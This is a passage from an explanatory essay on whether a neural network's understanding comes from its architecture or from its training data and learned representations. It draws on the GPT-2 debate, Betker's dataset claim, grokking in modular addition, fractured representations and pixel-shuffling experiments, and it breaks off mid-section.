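# Does understanding depend on a system's architecture, or on its data and the representations it learns?

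## What the question asks

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Engineers choose its design and show it many examples, but they do not write its behaviour by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the output improves. Such systems translate, write software and answer questions on most subjects, but they also make mistakes that nobody who understood the subject would make. The design may be unable to represent what the task needs, the examples may have left something out, or the network may have learned something shallow or wrong even though both were good enough. Philosophers argued over a version of this question long before computers, when they disagreed about how much of the human mind is there at birth and how much comes from experience.

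### One small network

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network on two family trees. One tree held twelve English people and the other twelve Italians, and each English person had an Italian counterpart in the same position. The trees reduce to 104 triples, each made up of a person, a relationship and a second person. Given the first two terms, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", the network had to produce the third.

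The experimenters first fixed a layout. There were 24 input units, one for each person, and another 12, one for each relationship (father, niece and so on). The person units fed a group of only 6 units, and the relationship units fed another 6. Both groups fed a middle layer of 12, which fed a further layer of 6, which drove the output units, one per person. This layout is the network's *architecture*, or design: the kinds of layers, their connections and their size, all settled before training begins. The experimenters also chose a *training objective*, the quantity that training improves. Here it was the total error, which training had to make as small as possible:

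$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2$$

For each training case *c* and each output unit *j*, *y* is the unit's actual activity and *d* is its desired activity.

Training changes the *weights*, one adjustable number for every connection. Hinton has written elsewhere that the connections determine whether one unit can influence another at all, and the weights determine how strongly. The weights started as small random numbers. After each sweep through the training triples, back-propagation calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moved each weight in the direction that lowered it, $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\, \partial E/\partial w$, where ε is a small constant. The version they ran also added a fraction of the previous step, which speeds up training. They ran 1,500 sweeps.

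Then they looked at the 6 units that received input from the person units. One separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced very similar patterns. Another unit encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. The input didn't mark any of these features, because each person had a separate input unit. *Learned representations* are patterns of internal activity like these, which a trained system uses to encode features of its input or of the world. Hinton pointed out in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) that earlier demonstrations of sensible generalisation had depended on an experimenter picking similar patterns for similar concepts. The family-tree network learned its patterns during training.

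Rumelhart and colleagues had held back 4 of the 104 triples, and the network got all 4 right. The test was very small, but it shows why generalising is difficult, since many settings of the weights would fit the 100 training triples and some of those would fail on the other 4. Whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well is its *inductive bias*. Some of that bias came from the network's design, which had to represent 24 people with 6 units and so could not keep a separate unit for each person. But the data mattered too. Rumelhart and colleagues attributed the shared features to the matching shape of the two trees. If the Italian family had had a quite different structure, a network with the same layers would presumably have shared fewer features between the families.

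### What causes it, and what it is

We can ask a causal question and a constitutive question about a network like this. The causal question is what determines which representations form. Researchers can answer it with experiments that change the layers but keep the family trees, or scramble the trees but keep the layers, and then check what the units encode. The constitutive question is what understanding consists in. Someone who knows every weight in the trained network may still wonder whether it understands kinship, and no further measurement will help until that person decides what would count as understanding.

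In their review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) give an example of how two scientists could agree on two programs' code and test scores and still disagree on the constitutive question. Both programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observed falls and answers correctly on 83% of the inputs in a test. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, ignoring air resistance, and scores 76%. A scientist who takes understanding to be performance on the test will rank LOOK-UP higher. Another, who takes performance only as evidence about what is inside the program, may well prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not.

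People often treat these questions as one. For example, someone who says that a language model cannot understand because it only predicts the next word may mean that training on prediction never produces good representations, which is a causal claim that can be tested. They may instead mean that representations learned this way would not amount to understanding however good they were, and test scores have no direct bearing on that claim.

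Chen and colleagues also distinguish a *base system*, which is a whole class such as all language models of a certain design, from a *trained system*, which is one particular model with its weights frozen. Blaming a failure on the architecture is a claim about the base system, but the evidence nearly always comes from trained systems, and a failure in one may disappear in the next system of the same general kind.

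### Four things people mean by understanding

Some people think understanding a subject means performing well across varied tasks in it. Precursors of this view include Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, and the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The view fits how engineers evaluate systems, but it requires more than a high score on one benchmark. For example, LOOK-UP fails when given a time that is missing from its table, while EQUATION still works.

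The history of one benchmark shows that scores can be unreliable evidence of understanding. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. If water goes from a bottle into a cup until *it* is full, "it" is the cup, but if "full" becomes "empty", "it" is the bottle. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the benchmark's history in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021). The winning program in a 2016 contest scored 58%, hardly better than guessing. By 2021 language models had reached about 97% on one standard set, roughly the human level. Some of that success came from shortcuts. If a sports car passes a mail truck because "it" was going faster, a model can get the answer because "sports car" and "fast" often appear together in text. Scores fell at first on a harder set of 44,000 sentences, from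 which researchers had tried to remove such shortcuts, but larger models then reached about 90% on that too. When a follow-up study gave credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right, the models again scored well below people.

Results like these push many researchers towards a second view, that understanding means having internal structure that tracks the subject. EQUATION has such structure, and arguably the family-tree network does too. When the structure mirrors the states of some part of the world and how they change, researchers call it a *world model*. The weakness of this view is that a system may have the structure but not use it. If a brain scan showed that someone's neurons encode Newton's law of gravitation, but that person habitually misapplied the law, few people would say they understood it.

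For other people, understanding requires reference, which is the connection between words and things. If a network labels a photograph "class 949", one family of theories holds that the label is about strawberries because the people who labelled the training pictures were looking at strawberries. On the same view, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers leads back to him. *Grounding* is the general term for whatever connects a symbol or representation to what it is about. A word's *inferential meaning* lies in its relations to other words and the inferences it licenses, while its *referential meaning* lies in its connection to things in the world. Some philosophers hold that language models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. Critics reply that reference requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate. The best-known sceptical thought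 experiments are John Searle's Chinese room, where a man answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus, which learns to imitate messages on an undersea cable.

Finally, some people use "understanding" to mean conscious experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not felt it, though she may know the word. As Chen and colleagues observe, conscious experience does not readily explain how LOOK-UP and EQUATION differ, and researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience.

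The dispute over architecture and data is mostly about internal structure, and performance is the main evidence for that structure. The causal question is clear when asked about internal structure, because researchers can test, for example, what made the family-tree network encode generations. A separate objection concerns reference. It holds that *correlational learning*, which is learning from which things occur together without being given causes or meanings, leaves words unconnected to the world however good the internal structure is. Consciousness plays little part in either side's argument. A theory that makes understanding depend on consciousness has to explain which systems are conscious, and experiments on training data will not show that.

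### The argument over GPT-2

The dispute took its present form around GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 used the transformer architecture, which let it draw on earlier words when processing each word. It had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites.

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated GPT-2 as a nearly ideal experiment for deciding between two old positions. Nativists, from Plato and Kant to Noam Chomsky, hold that intelligence grows from built-in starting points, such as a grammar or a basic grasp of objects. Empiricists, whom he traced to John Locke, hold that it comes almost entirely from experience. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or categories such as noun and verb, and no prior notion of space, time or objects. Marcus granted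 that no learner is literally a blank slate, but GPT-2 came close, and it was trained on more text than almost any system before it.

Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency, its ability to stay on topic and its tolerance of typing errors, then tested it on small problems. It answered that two trophies on a table plus one more made five, and that four plates with one cookie each made 24 cookies. It could continue "I grew up in Rome" with a claim to speak fluent Italian, but it gave Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. It scored about 20.6% on his own pilot benchmark. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus answered that prediction is only a component of comprehension. A reader also has to work out who did what to whom and in what order, and GPT-2 could not do so reliably.

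Marcus rejected two explanations that blamed the data. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had attributed the arithmetic failures to something peculiar to numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. Marcus replied with similar failures about people, animals and places. He answered the complaint that a system trained only on text had no fair chance by saying that people understand things from text all the time, and he quoted a six-word story about unworn baby shoes. The story works on readers who have seen shoes and babies, so his reply is weaker than it looks. He called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed." In a Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said he wanted systems that give "top-down" knowledge of how the world works equal standing with the "bottom-up"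 correlations that language models are good at.

Marcus's evidence did not fully support his conclusion, because he generalized from one trained system, GPT-2, to a whole class of systems. Some of his examples even suggest a shortage of data, since he chose Mykonos and the other smaller places partly because the training text presumably said less about them.

Douglas Summers-Stay, an AI researcher, looked at the same model and judged it less harshly. He agreed that GPT-2 had no sense organs or conscious experience, but thought that requiring them for understanding set the bar too high. Someone who never fought in Vietnam can still learn a good deal about the war from books, and he called what such a reader gains "abstract understanding". A reader who has it can define a term, use it properly, answer questions about it, add details and summarise. GPT-2 could do much of this. When asked ten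 times what "decapitated" meant in a sentence about Indiana Jones, it repeatedly mentioned cutting off and killing, but mentioned a head only once. Summers-Stay concluded that its concept was approximately right. In the terms used above, he credited GPT-2 with a fair amount of inferential meaning.

He was as frank as Marcus about the failures, but his explanations are more useful because they attribute the failures to different parts of the system. GPT-2 hardly distinguished a sentence from its opposite. It gave about the same probability to the claim that people need air conditioning on a hot day as to the claim that they don't. He suspected the cause was the training, which used only sentences that make sense and never required the model to avoid ones that don't, and he pointed to a changed objective that helped. The model also named both Barack Obama and Donald Trump as the current president.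 The training text spanned several years and contained both answers, so the contradiction came from the data, but GPT-2 also had no mechanism for detecting it, which is a fault in the system itself.

The blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that newer models soon fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 but denied that the underlying problem had gone away. He offered to bet that a GPT-4 with basically the same architecture and more data would still fail at physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander described the pattern in *My Bet*: critics find a failure and call it a sign of missing intelligence, a bigger model of the same sort gets it right, and the critics find a subtler failure. This pattern counts against any argument based on a particular failure, but it does not show whether more data or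 greater size fixed the failures, and size is part of a model's design.

Mitchell's essay combined the two diagnoses. She argued that a machine exposed only to language cannot come to understand the world, which is a complaint about data. But she also recommended changing the design by building in the basic principles of space, time and objects that some psychologists believe infants are born with. By contrast, James Betker of OpenAI claimed in 2023 that a model's dataset determines what it becomes.

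### What leading models learn from now

"Text predictor" was a fair description of GPT-2 but no longer covers the leading systems. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the form's top brackets for every kind of data. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 10 billion tokens at roughly four bytes each, so the text alone has grown at least a thousandfold. The newer model's training data also includes synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models and examples that the company made with experienced professionals to represent real work.

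OpenAI states that transcripts, captions or metadata replace part of the audio and video in the corpus. It describes the corpus as one for a model that takes in several media and outputs text. Mitchell's phrase about a machine exposed only to language therefore no longer applies, though how much the pictures and recordings add to what captions provide is a separate question.

The objective has changed as well. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a large fixed body of data, as GPT-2 did. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a grade, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely, so the model learns partly from the results of what it does. In the model's system card, a safety report, OpenAI mentions changes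 to both the composition of the pre-training data and the grading. According to OpenAI's developer page for *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can also search the web, run code and operate a computer when in use, which gives it access to facts that its weights do not hold.

OpenAI changed both the data and the objective between GPT-2 and a model like this, so Marcus's examples about trophies and cookies cannot show which change mattered more. Finding out requires experiments that change one factor and keep the others fixed.

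## The argument that learned representations decide the matter

One answer gives learning nearly all the credit. A network starts with random weights and can do nothing useful, so whatever it later understands must have come from training. Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. A network with random weights understands nothing.
2. Networks of one design, trained on different data, acquire different competences.
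3. Networks of different designs, trained on the same data, end up alike.
4. Therefore what a network learns fixes what it understands, and its design does not.

The first premise is mostly conceptual. If understanding means having internal structure that tracks a subject, random numbers will almost never provide it. Researchers can also test this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the positions of the discs from the model's internal activity, and it got about 98% of the squares right. As Freeborn (2026) points out in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, similar probes failed on a network with random weights, so the representation of the board came from training. Strictly, the random weights explain the failure, not the lack of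 training itself. If an engineer copied the trained weights into a new network with the same layers, the copy would predict moves exactly as well as the original without ever having processed a game.

There is plenty of evidence for the second premise. Othello-GPT has the same kind of design as GPT-2, but it produces Othello moves instead of English. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a subtler difference between two versions of Othello-GPT, one that Li and colleagues trained on random legal moves and one that they trained on games by expert players. The version trained on random moves chose a move based mainly on the squares that made it legal, while the version trained on expert games also took distant squares into account, much as an expert considers the whole position.

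The third premise also needs evidence and is much harder to establish. It also matters philosophically because, as Culcu (2025) notes in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, different designs should converge if networks discover real patterns, whereas each design's biases matter if networks construct useful ones. Newer and larger models trained on Othello offer some support for convergence, since they developed board representations much like the original model's. But "alike" could mean that two networks give the same outputs or that they have the same internal structure, and the argument depends on the second meaning.

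The conclusion also relies on an unstated premise, that understanding consists of something inside the network. Anyone who thinks meaning depends on a connection to things outside the network could accept all three stated premises and still reject the conclusion.

### Betker's claim about datasets

James Betker states the third premise unusually bluntly. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, a blog post about training many generative models in nearly a year at OpenAI, he reported that almost every model trained on the same dataset ended up at the same point, given enough weights and training time (jbetker, 2023). Large image generators built from convolutional layers, which process a picture in small patches, produced the same images as generators built from transformers. Models that generate an image piece by piece matched models that start from noise and gradually remove it. He concluded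 that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that names such as ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

The post is a few paragraphs long and contains no measurements, so its evidence is the testimony of an experienced engineer. Its requirement of "enough weights" is also a concession to architecture, because a network's size is part of its design.

Betker later narrowed the claim considerably in an online discussion of the post. He agreed that architecture matters, and compared a convolutional network and a transformer to two children raised in the same household, one of whom has a severe disability. He said he had meant that two large networks with the same basic components, trained for long enough on the same data, give surprisingly similar typical responses. He proposed a hypothetical test with two pairs of models. The first pair is a transformer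 and a Mamba model, a rival design that carries a running summary of the text forward, both trained on the same large collection of text. The second pair is two transformers trained on different collections, one made up of Reddit comments. If all the models reached the same score on a standard test of knowledge, Betker would bet heavily that the first pair would answer almost identically and the second pair quite differently.

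This qualified claim is more plausible than "nothing else", but it supports the argument less, and it is still a conjecture. Requiring equal scores also removes much of the difference a design could make, because a worse design would normally score lower or need far more training. The qualification is also hard to reconcile with the original post, whose leading example compared convolutional networks with transformers. The remaining claim is that data determine the typical outputs of designs that are already good enough.

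### Why behaviour does not settle it

Even if Betker is right about outputs, two systems with the same outputs may work differently. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine, often called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a huge table. Its makers have filled the table in advance with a sensible reply for every point in the conversation. The machine behaves like an intelligent speaker, but it only finds entries and prints them. Beckmann and Queloz observe that sceptics treat language models as real-world approximations of Blockhead.

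Nobody could build Blockhead. Even for conversations of 100 words, with only 100 options for each word, its lookup table would have to cover $100^{100} = 10^{200}$ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A defender of behavioural tests may therefore reply that Blockhead is irrelevant in practice, since any real system that talks well must be doing something cleverer than looking up replies.

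But a complete table is possible for a smaller subject. Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves 13. There are only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs, so a table of every answer would fit easily on a phone. The LOOK-UP program in the earlier example failed on times that were missing from its table, but this table has no gaps. The table and a program that really adds and divides would both give the right answer to every question, so we couldn't tell them apart by testing their answers.

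If understanding is just performance, the two programs understand modular addition equally well. That position is consistent, but most people would say that the table doesn't understand addition at all, and anyone who agrees accepts that understanding depends on something inside the system.

### Two accounts of the inside

Beckmann and Queloz start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They divide understanding in language models into three tiers, each with its own kind of internal mechanism.

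The lowest tier is *conceptual understanding*. A model has it when it forms a *feature*, which is a direction in the space of its internal activity that stands for one thing across many descriptions of it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses came only when the bridge was present. This shows only a correlation, so Beckmann and Queloz also require that the feature help produce the model's behaviour. The Anthropic researchers tested this by fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model then claimed to be the bridge when they asked it about its own physical form.

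The next tier up is *state-of-the-world understanding*, which requires the model to connect features in ways that reflect how things happen to be. The connection can be a fixed fact, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or a changing one, such as the position in a game of Othello. The highest tier is *principled understanding*, in which the model has a compact *circuit*, a group of components that computes the answer for a whole class of cases, and no longer relies on memorised ones. Beckmann and Queloz stress that one model can use circuits for some tasks and crude shortcuts for others, so it is a mistake to ask which tier language models as a class belong to.

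Freeborn proposes a single definition that could apply to people, machines or even organisations. A system has *systematic understanding* of some property of a target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains a part that works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- This internal model tracks the property without memorising it.
- *Bridge principles*, meaning stable links such as the rule that turns a number into an input, connect the internal model to the target.
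- The system can use the internal model to derive the property, at least approximately.

The ban on memorising does most of the work, and Freeborn makes it precise in two ways. One is a test of robustness, which requires that predictions stay about the same when irrelevant details change. The other compares lengths of description. If $D$ is the data, $H$ is a hypothesis about them and $L$ is the length of the shortest code for something, then the hypothesis captures a pattern only if

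$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

The inequality means that the hypothesis, together with whatever it leaves unexplained, must take less space to state than the data. This is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because a system can compress its data by exploiting a coincidence in the sample, such as a background that appears in most photographs of cows. Understanding comes in degrees because compression and robustness do.

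Freeborn also requires that the bridge principles be fixed when the system goes into use, and that the system apply them automatically. An outside scientist cannot supply an interpretation afterwards and credit the system with it.

### Both accounts applied to modular addition

Both papers discuss networks that learned addition modulo 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on some pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the others, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

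Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network computed. It treats each number as an angle on a circle with 113 positions. To add two numbers it combines their angles, using the rule from school trigonometry that

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y.$$

Going past the top of the circle brings the angle back round, which takes care of the remainder without any division. The network then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

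$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 112. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. With $k = 1$ alone, the neighbouring answers would each score about 0.998, which is too close for comfort. Faster frequencies separate the neighbours but produce false peaks elsewhere, and adding up about five frequencies leaves only the right answer with a high score on all of them.

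According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network has principled understanding after the jump, because a single circuit produces all the answers. Before the jump, it stored something closer to a collection of separate facts, such as that 55 and 71 make 13.

Freeborn trained a similar network on 60% of the pairs and, applying his four conditions, reached much the same conclusion. The bridge principles were in place from the start, since each number had its own input symbol and the highest score counted as the answer. The early network could also produce answers, but it failed because it had memorised and so had no adequate model of addition. After the jump, Freeborn analysed the network's table of scores and found it concentrated on a small set of frequencies, as it should be if the rule depends only on the sum.

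The complete table of answers passes any robustness test because it is right everywhere, so only the test of length can exclude it. But by the dimensions that Freeborn gives, his network has roughly 400,000 weights, many more than the table has entries, so a literal printout of the network would be longer than the table. Freeborn speaks of *effective* description length, though, and the rule that the weights carry out is short. Showing that a network has compressed anything therefore requires finding the rule first, and nobody has done that for most of what a large language model does.

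The example also weakens the argument it seems to support. Grokking in these experiments depended on *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that the experimenters added to the error. According to Freeborn, a network trained without it goes on memorising indefinitely. So if two networks had the same layers and training pairs but different training objectives, one could learn the rule while the other only memorised the pairs. The four steps of the argument leave out the training objective.

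### One picture from two kinds of training

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a more striking effect of training. Each of their networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole image, which therefore shows its output for every input in its domain. Researchers can also draw the activity of each unit inside the network as a picture, to see how the network builds up its output.

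One of the pictures was a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm made the next generation by changing the weights and connections of the networks that generated them. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers and random starting weights, and trained it conventionally to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks produced effectively identical images.

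The two networks' internal representations did not match. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The conventionally trained network showed no such symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output, and its units formed a patchwork of patterns, many of which looked nothing like a skull. Changing single weights in the evolved network changed the height of the mouth or made one eye wink, while doing the same in the other network produced meaningless distortions.

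Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, here the shape of half a face, in disconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should vary independently interfere with each other. They suspect that large language models have the same fault, and cite some signs of it in older models. GPT-3 gave the correct total for three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials. For three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time instead of nine.

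The two skull networks give the same output for every input but differ in their internal organisation, which makes them a modest, real counterpart to Block's thought experiment. An account based only on outputs would treat them as equals, but a structural account would not. The difference could have practical consequences, because a network that represents the symmetry once can be adjusted to draw other faces, while one that represents each side separately has to be corrected in many places.

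The evolved and conventionally trained networks are weaker evidence about which factor made the difference. They ended up with the same layers, but the evolved network had grown its connections during the search, so its design was partly a product of that search. When the researchers tried conventional training on the raw evolved layout, it could not reproduce the skull. The evolved network also never had the finished picture as a target, and the visitors who chose among its ancestors presumably preferred images that looked like something. The two methods therefore differed in their goals, their feedback and the route they took. The comparison does show that neither a network's final design nor its final behaviour determines what it represents.

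Kumar and colleagues found similar results for two other Picbreeder images and for networks with more standard units, and they checked that the disorder was not just an effect of how they viewed the activity. But they studied a toy domain, and they do not claim that all gradient-based training produces fractured representations. Their case about language models is also hard to test from outside, because they expect the visible signs of fracture to fade as models improve, even if the representations remain fractured.

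Freeborn gives a plausible reason why patchworks should be common. A flexible network can fit its data in many ways, and small local improvements tend to reach a patchwork before they reach a general rule. Once the error is low, the objective does little to change the network further. In modular addition, weight decay pushed the network towards a general rule, and more restrictive designs can sometimes do the same.

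### Does the conclusion follow?

A rectangle's area depends on both its length and its width. By the same argument, though, only length would matter, because a rectangle of zero length has no area, and rectangles of equal width but different lengths have different areas. People often credit the psychologist Donald Hebb with using this comparison to answer the question of whether heredity or environment matters more.

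The first two premises about networks have this form. They show that suitable weights are necessary and that changing the data changes the result, but both would still be true if design mattered a great deal. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which can look true in a narrow sample even when it is false. Someone who measured only rectangles between 9.9 and 10.1 centimetres wide would find that length predicted area almost perfectly. Similarly, an engineer who mostly compares large, well-tuned networks has looked at a small range of designs, chosen because they were already known to work.

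The rectangle shows that the inference is invalid, but the conclusion could still be true, because data and design need not combine by multiplication. Perhaps a network learns the lesser of what its data contain and what its design can absorb. Then improving an inadequate design would help a great deal, but among designs that can absorb everything in the data, only the data would matter. Betker's talk of "enough weights and training time" suggests something like this. Which designs are adequate, and for which subjects, remains an open question.

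Freeborn describes a case in which the same data led to different understanding. He built two systems to predict the position of Mars in the sky from a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations. One fitted curves directly to the planet's changing longitude and latitude. The other was built to assume, as Johannes Kepler did, that Mars orbits the Sun in an ellipse and sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so it only had to learn the particulars of the orbit. Both predicted positions with some success, but only the second modelled an orbit. It arrived at an eccentricity (how far the ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, where the modern value is about 0.093, and a period of 687.05 days, which is close to the true one.

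Freeborn admits that much of the credit belongs to whoever built Kepler's assumptions into the second system, and he leaves open whether a more powerful network could succeed without those assumptions. The dataset was also tiny, and built-in assumptions help most when data are scarce. The case therefore refutes the claim that a system's data always determine whether it understands, but it has little bearing on models trained on trillions of words.

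All of this concerns how representations arise. The constitutive claim, that understanding *is* a matter of representations, can still be true even if design has a large part in producing them. The modular-addition network's circuit computes the right remainder for pairs that weren't in the training data. The training pairs, the layers and the weight decay explain how the circuit formed. A copy made in the same way as the copy of Othello-GPT would also contain the circuit, and on a structural account it would understand modular addition as well as the original does.

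Some philosophers would object to that last step. On one family of theories, an internal state represents something only if a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument that training counts as such a history, which would allow language models to have real representations. On this view, the copied network presumably inherits its functions from the original. A network whose weights matched by chance would have no such functions, even though it would give the same answers.

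Even on the constitutive claim, design still matters. The same weights in a different arrangement of layers would compute something else, so a representation exists only in a network with a certain architecture. On Freeborn's account, the system that understands also includes the rules that turn numbers into inputs and scores into answers, which engineers usually choose before training starts. On a structural account, then, the whole trained system understands, including the parts that were not learned in training.

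## The comparison with a person raised on distorted input

If design and training both contribute to what a network understands, a failure could come from either. One defence of the design compares the network with a person. It develops the complaint, which Marcus rejected in the case of GPT-2, that a system trained only on text never had a fair chance. The argument can be reconstructed like this:

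1. A normal human brain can support understanding.
2. If someone's senses had delivered distorted input from birth, that person would have formed wrong concepts, or would lack some concepts altogether.
3. We would blame the input for this, not the brain.
4. A network trained on poor data is in a similar position.
5. Therefore the network's failures do not show that its design is at fault.

"Distorted" could mean several things, and they differ in how much a learner could recover. Suppose the world is in state $z$ and the senses deliver $x = g(z)$, so the learner only ever receives $x$. There are four cases:

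- The input is *relabelled* if $g$ is one-to-one, which means that different states always produce different inputs. Goggles that turn the view upside down do this. The input still contains all the information about $z$, so a learner could in principle recover the whole structure of the world.
- The input is *impoverished* if $g$ merges states, as colour blindness does with some shades of red and green. No learner can tell merged states apart from a single input.
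- The input is *staged* if it accurately reports a world that follows false rules, such as a film set where someone has spent their whole life. A learner could master the rules of the set but might never find out that they fail elsewhere.
- The input is *scrambled* if something destroys its structure. Here $x$ also depends on a random ingredient $r$ that changes every time, so $x = g(z, r)$. In the extreme case $x$ has nothing to do with $z$, and there is nothing about the world to learn.

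### Shuffling the pixels

Suppose someone shuffles the pixels of every training picture in the same random way. The pictures would look like static to a person, but the shuffle is one-to-one, so this is a case of relabelled input.

In a *fully connected* network, each unit in the first layer receives every pixel through a separate weight. If $x$ is the list of pixel values and $W$ is the table of weights, the units receive $Wx$. Shuffling turns $x$ into $Px$, where $P$ is a matrix that only reorders the list. Now reorder the weights to match, by replacing $W$ with $WP^{\top}$. Because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$,

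$$(WP^{\top})(Px) = Wx.$$

So for every network that works on ordinary pictures, another works equally well on the shuffled ones. Training finds it just as easily, because the random starting weights favor no order of pixels and the formula for changing a weight doesn't depend on where its pixel lies in the picture.

The early layers of a *convolutional* network, by contrast, apply one small set of weights, often covering 3 by 3 pixels, at every position in the picture. This design suits pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related and a pattern such as an edge can appear anywhere. After the shuffle, neighbouring pixels are usually unrelated, and an edge becomes a scatter of dots whose arrangement depends on where the edge was.

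Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained both kinds of network from scratch on ordinary pictures and on shuffled ones, without changing the training settings. These were the best accuracies on test pictures:

| Pictures | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
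| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The fully connected network's accuracy on shuffled pictures was within 0.1 points of its accuracy on the originals. The convolutional network lost more than 31 points when the photographs were shuffled, and it did worse than the fully connected network on shuffled pictures every time. It still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Ivan explains that a fixed shuffle leaves pictures of the same class similar to each other and different from the rest. The network's most common mistake was still confusing cats and dogs. When he replaced its convolutional layers with two that combined more widely spaced pixels, accuracy on the shuffled photographs rose to 62%.

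The algebra for the fully connected network also applies to a transformer that receives each pixel as a separate item, with a learned code for its position. If the codes start out random, shuffling every picture's pixels in the same way only changes which code goes with which place, so on average the transformer should learn to classify shuffled pictures as well as ordinary ones. A transformer that first cuts the picture into square patches has a little of the convolutional network's assumption about neighbours built in, so shuffling pixels across patches could reduce its accuracy.

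These results are a problem for the third step of the argument, in which we must blame either the input or the brain. The same shuffle lowered one design's accuracy and left another's unchanged. The shuffled photographs still contained everything needed to classify them, so the convolutional network's accuracy fell because its built-in assumption didn't match its input. The same assumption presumably helped it reach 88.9% on ordinary photographs.

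If each picture's pixels were instead shuffled in their own random order, only the number of pixels of each brightness would be preserved, and no architecture could recover the rest. For handwritten digits, those counts are still a small clue, because an 8 usually takes more ink than a 1.

Relabelled input can be hard to learn from, though. A cipher with a fixed key is one-to-one, so it preserves all the information in a picture. But a good cipher turns two nearly identical pictures into completely different strings of numbers, so no realistic learner could use that information. An actual brain or network may therefore recover far less than a learner could "in principle".

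### Losing one of two bits

Impoverished input sets a limit that no design can get round. To see how, take a world with four states, the seasons counted from the solstices and equinoxes. Two yes-or-no facts identify each season:

| Season | Is the day longer than the night? (*a*) | Are the days getting longer? (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0 |
| Winter | 0 | 1 |

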